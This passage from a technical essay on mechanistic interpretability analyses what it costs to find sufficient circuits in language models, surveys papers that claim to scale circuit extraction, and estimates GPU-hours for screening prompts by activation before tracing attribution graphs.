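Limiting the search to shallow networks doesn't make the intractable searches fast, and neither does accepting a set slightly larger than the smallest one. The result on counting is a problem for any criterion that treats every sufficient circuit as a coverage unit, because computing the total is intractable even for one input.

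In the fast version, a program can find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit by removing neurons in a fixed order and using binary search to locate the point where the output changes. Suppose the tester keeps s in the four-neuron network and removes the others in the order h1, h2, h3 on the input (1,1,1). The output stays the same when the tester removes h1 but changes when h2 is removed as well. The circuit is therefore h2, h3 and s, with h2 as the neuron whose removal changes the output. It still includes the useless h3, and the reverse order would have given h1 and s instead.

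*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) counts how many times different searches must check whether the circuit left after removing components still works. For a network with n components, binary search needs about log n checks. One pass through the components needs n, and repeating the pass until no single component can be removed needs up to n². With Llama's 458,752 neurons and 0.004 seconds per check, binary search would take less than a tenth of a second, one pass would take 31 minutes, and repeated passes would take up to 27 years.

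Even the slowest of these searches can leave unnecessary parts. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a circuit takes the exclusive-or of three components that compute x2, x1 and x1. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the result is x2. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, but removing both doesn't. Hadad and colleagues also have methods that prove a circuit matches the model over a whole region of inputs, which sampled tests can't do. They have applied them only to image models, and each check takes much more computation than a forward pass.

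A particular trained network may take less computation to analyze than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues note that some of the single-input problems can be converted into SAT, a standard logic problem that is hard in the worst case but that existing solvers often handle well. Some problems also become manageable when one quantity is small, such as the number of neurons being tested. To check whether 20 suspected backup neurons are redundant, a tester can remove every possible subset of them, which takes about a million forward passes, or 70 minutes.

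Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that finding circuits in trained networks is not easy in general. Their results could explain why current methods often disagree or return circuits with unnecessary parts. But coverage only requires a circuit that a method finds consistently, so there is no need to search for the smallest one. The attribution-graph method avoids this search by calculating each node's influence and then applying a cut-off, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining nodes are enough to produce the output or that all of them are needed.

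### Methods that claim to scale

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports circuits from models with up to 70 billion parameters. The method merges the nodes of an attribution graph into larger and larger groups, then uses a trained network to choose which groups to search. A circuit of 347 nodes kept 82% of Llama-70B's accuracy on modular arithmetic.

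There are good reasons to doubt these figures. The paper gives the running time for the 70-billion-parameter model as 28,400 seconds (about 7.9 hours) in one place and 28.4 hours in another. It attributes the search's efficiency to the grouping step, but reports that the method took only 0.3 times as long without it. It also reports that an exhaustive search on GPT-2 Small found 47 nodes in four hours. Those nodes alone have about 140 trillion subsets, so checking them all in that time would require about ten billion checks a second. The method also leaves out attention, and its transcoders fail to explain 15% to 20% of the variation in the activations.

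*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso as an alternative to methods based on interventions. Its analysis finds that whether CircuitLasso or EAP-IG takes less computation depends on how many places in the model the researcher wants to examine. If CircuitLasso estimates connections from how activations vary across many prompts, as its name suggests, it would produce one circuit for a whole task, whereas coverage requires a record of what happened on each test.

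The tracing method of Arora and colleagues has the strongest evidence that it can be used at scale. They ran it on 10,000 prompts and also applied it to Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large as Llama-3.1-8B. But Qwen3-32B is still much smaller than the leading commercial models, and the 10,000 prompts were all short sums.

### Screening by activations before tracing

A tester can reduce the cost by recording activations for every prompt and tracing only those that look unusual. If N is the number of prompts and f is the share that the tester traces, then

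```
total cost  =  N × (cost of screening + f × cost of one graph)
```

The screen could measure how far a prompt's activations are from those of the nearest prompt in a reference set, as surprise coverage does. Gradient times activation would work better, because it also changes when the model uses the same neurons differently. The table gives GPU-hours for a million prompts, based on the times above and leaving out the comparisons, which take little time.

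| Plan | 8.6 seconds per graph | 20 minutes per graph |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every prompt | 2,400 | 333,333 |
| Screen by activation, trace 1% | 25 | 3,334 |
| Screen by gradient times activation, trace 1% | 27 | 3,337 |

Two-stage methods have worked well within single prompts. Syed and colleagues found better circuits by running edge attribution patching and then ACDC on what remained. Zhang and Wang corrected only the components whose estimates looked unreliable, which gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. Neither result shows that activations are a good guide to which prompts need tracing.

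Suppose 500 of the million prompts follow a route that no earlier test followed, and the screen puts 60% of them in the traced 1%. The tester would find 300 of them and miss the other 200. Tracing 10,000 prompts chosen at random would find about five.

Some of the missed prompts would have ordinary activations in an unusual combination. In the faulty four-neuron network, where h2 has lost its connection to s, the tests (1,1,1) and (0,0,0) give correct answers and (0,1,0) gives a wrong one. Every neuron's activation on (0,1,0) also occurs on one of the other two tests, so a screen that checks neurons one at a time wouldn't select it. A screen that compares whole patterns could, because (0,1,0) activates both h2 and s, while (1,1,1) activates h2 but not s, and (0,0,0) activates s but not h2.

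The prompts that pass the screen may be the hardest to explain. Transcoders represent unfamiliar text poorly, as the scrambled password request to Haiku showed, so the tester could use most of the available compute on graphs with many error terms. Graphs built from neurons would avoid this problem, but they still wouldn't show why attention moved information between tokens.

The rule for selecting prompts also affects the score. If the tester always traces the most unusual 1% of prompts, adding prompts to the suite can push earlier ones below the cut-off, and coverage could fall. A threshold fixed in advance avoids this, but then the tester can't predict how many graphs the suite will need.

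Tracing a random sample of the prompts that the screen rejected would show how much it misses. A sample of 1,000 would take 2.4 GPU-hours at the faster rate. If none followed a new route, the tester could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all rejected prompts did, which could still be almost 3,000 of the 990,000.
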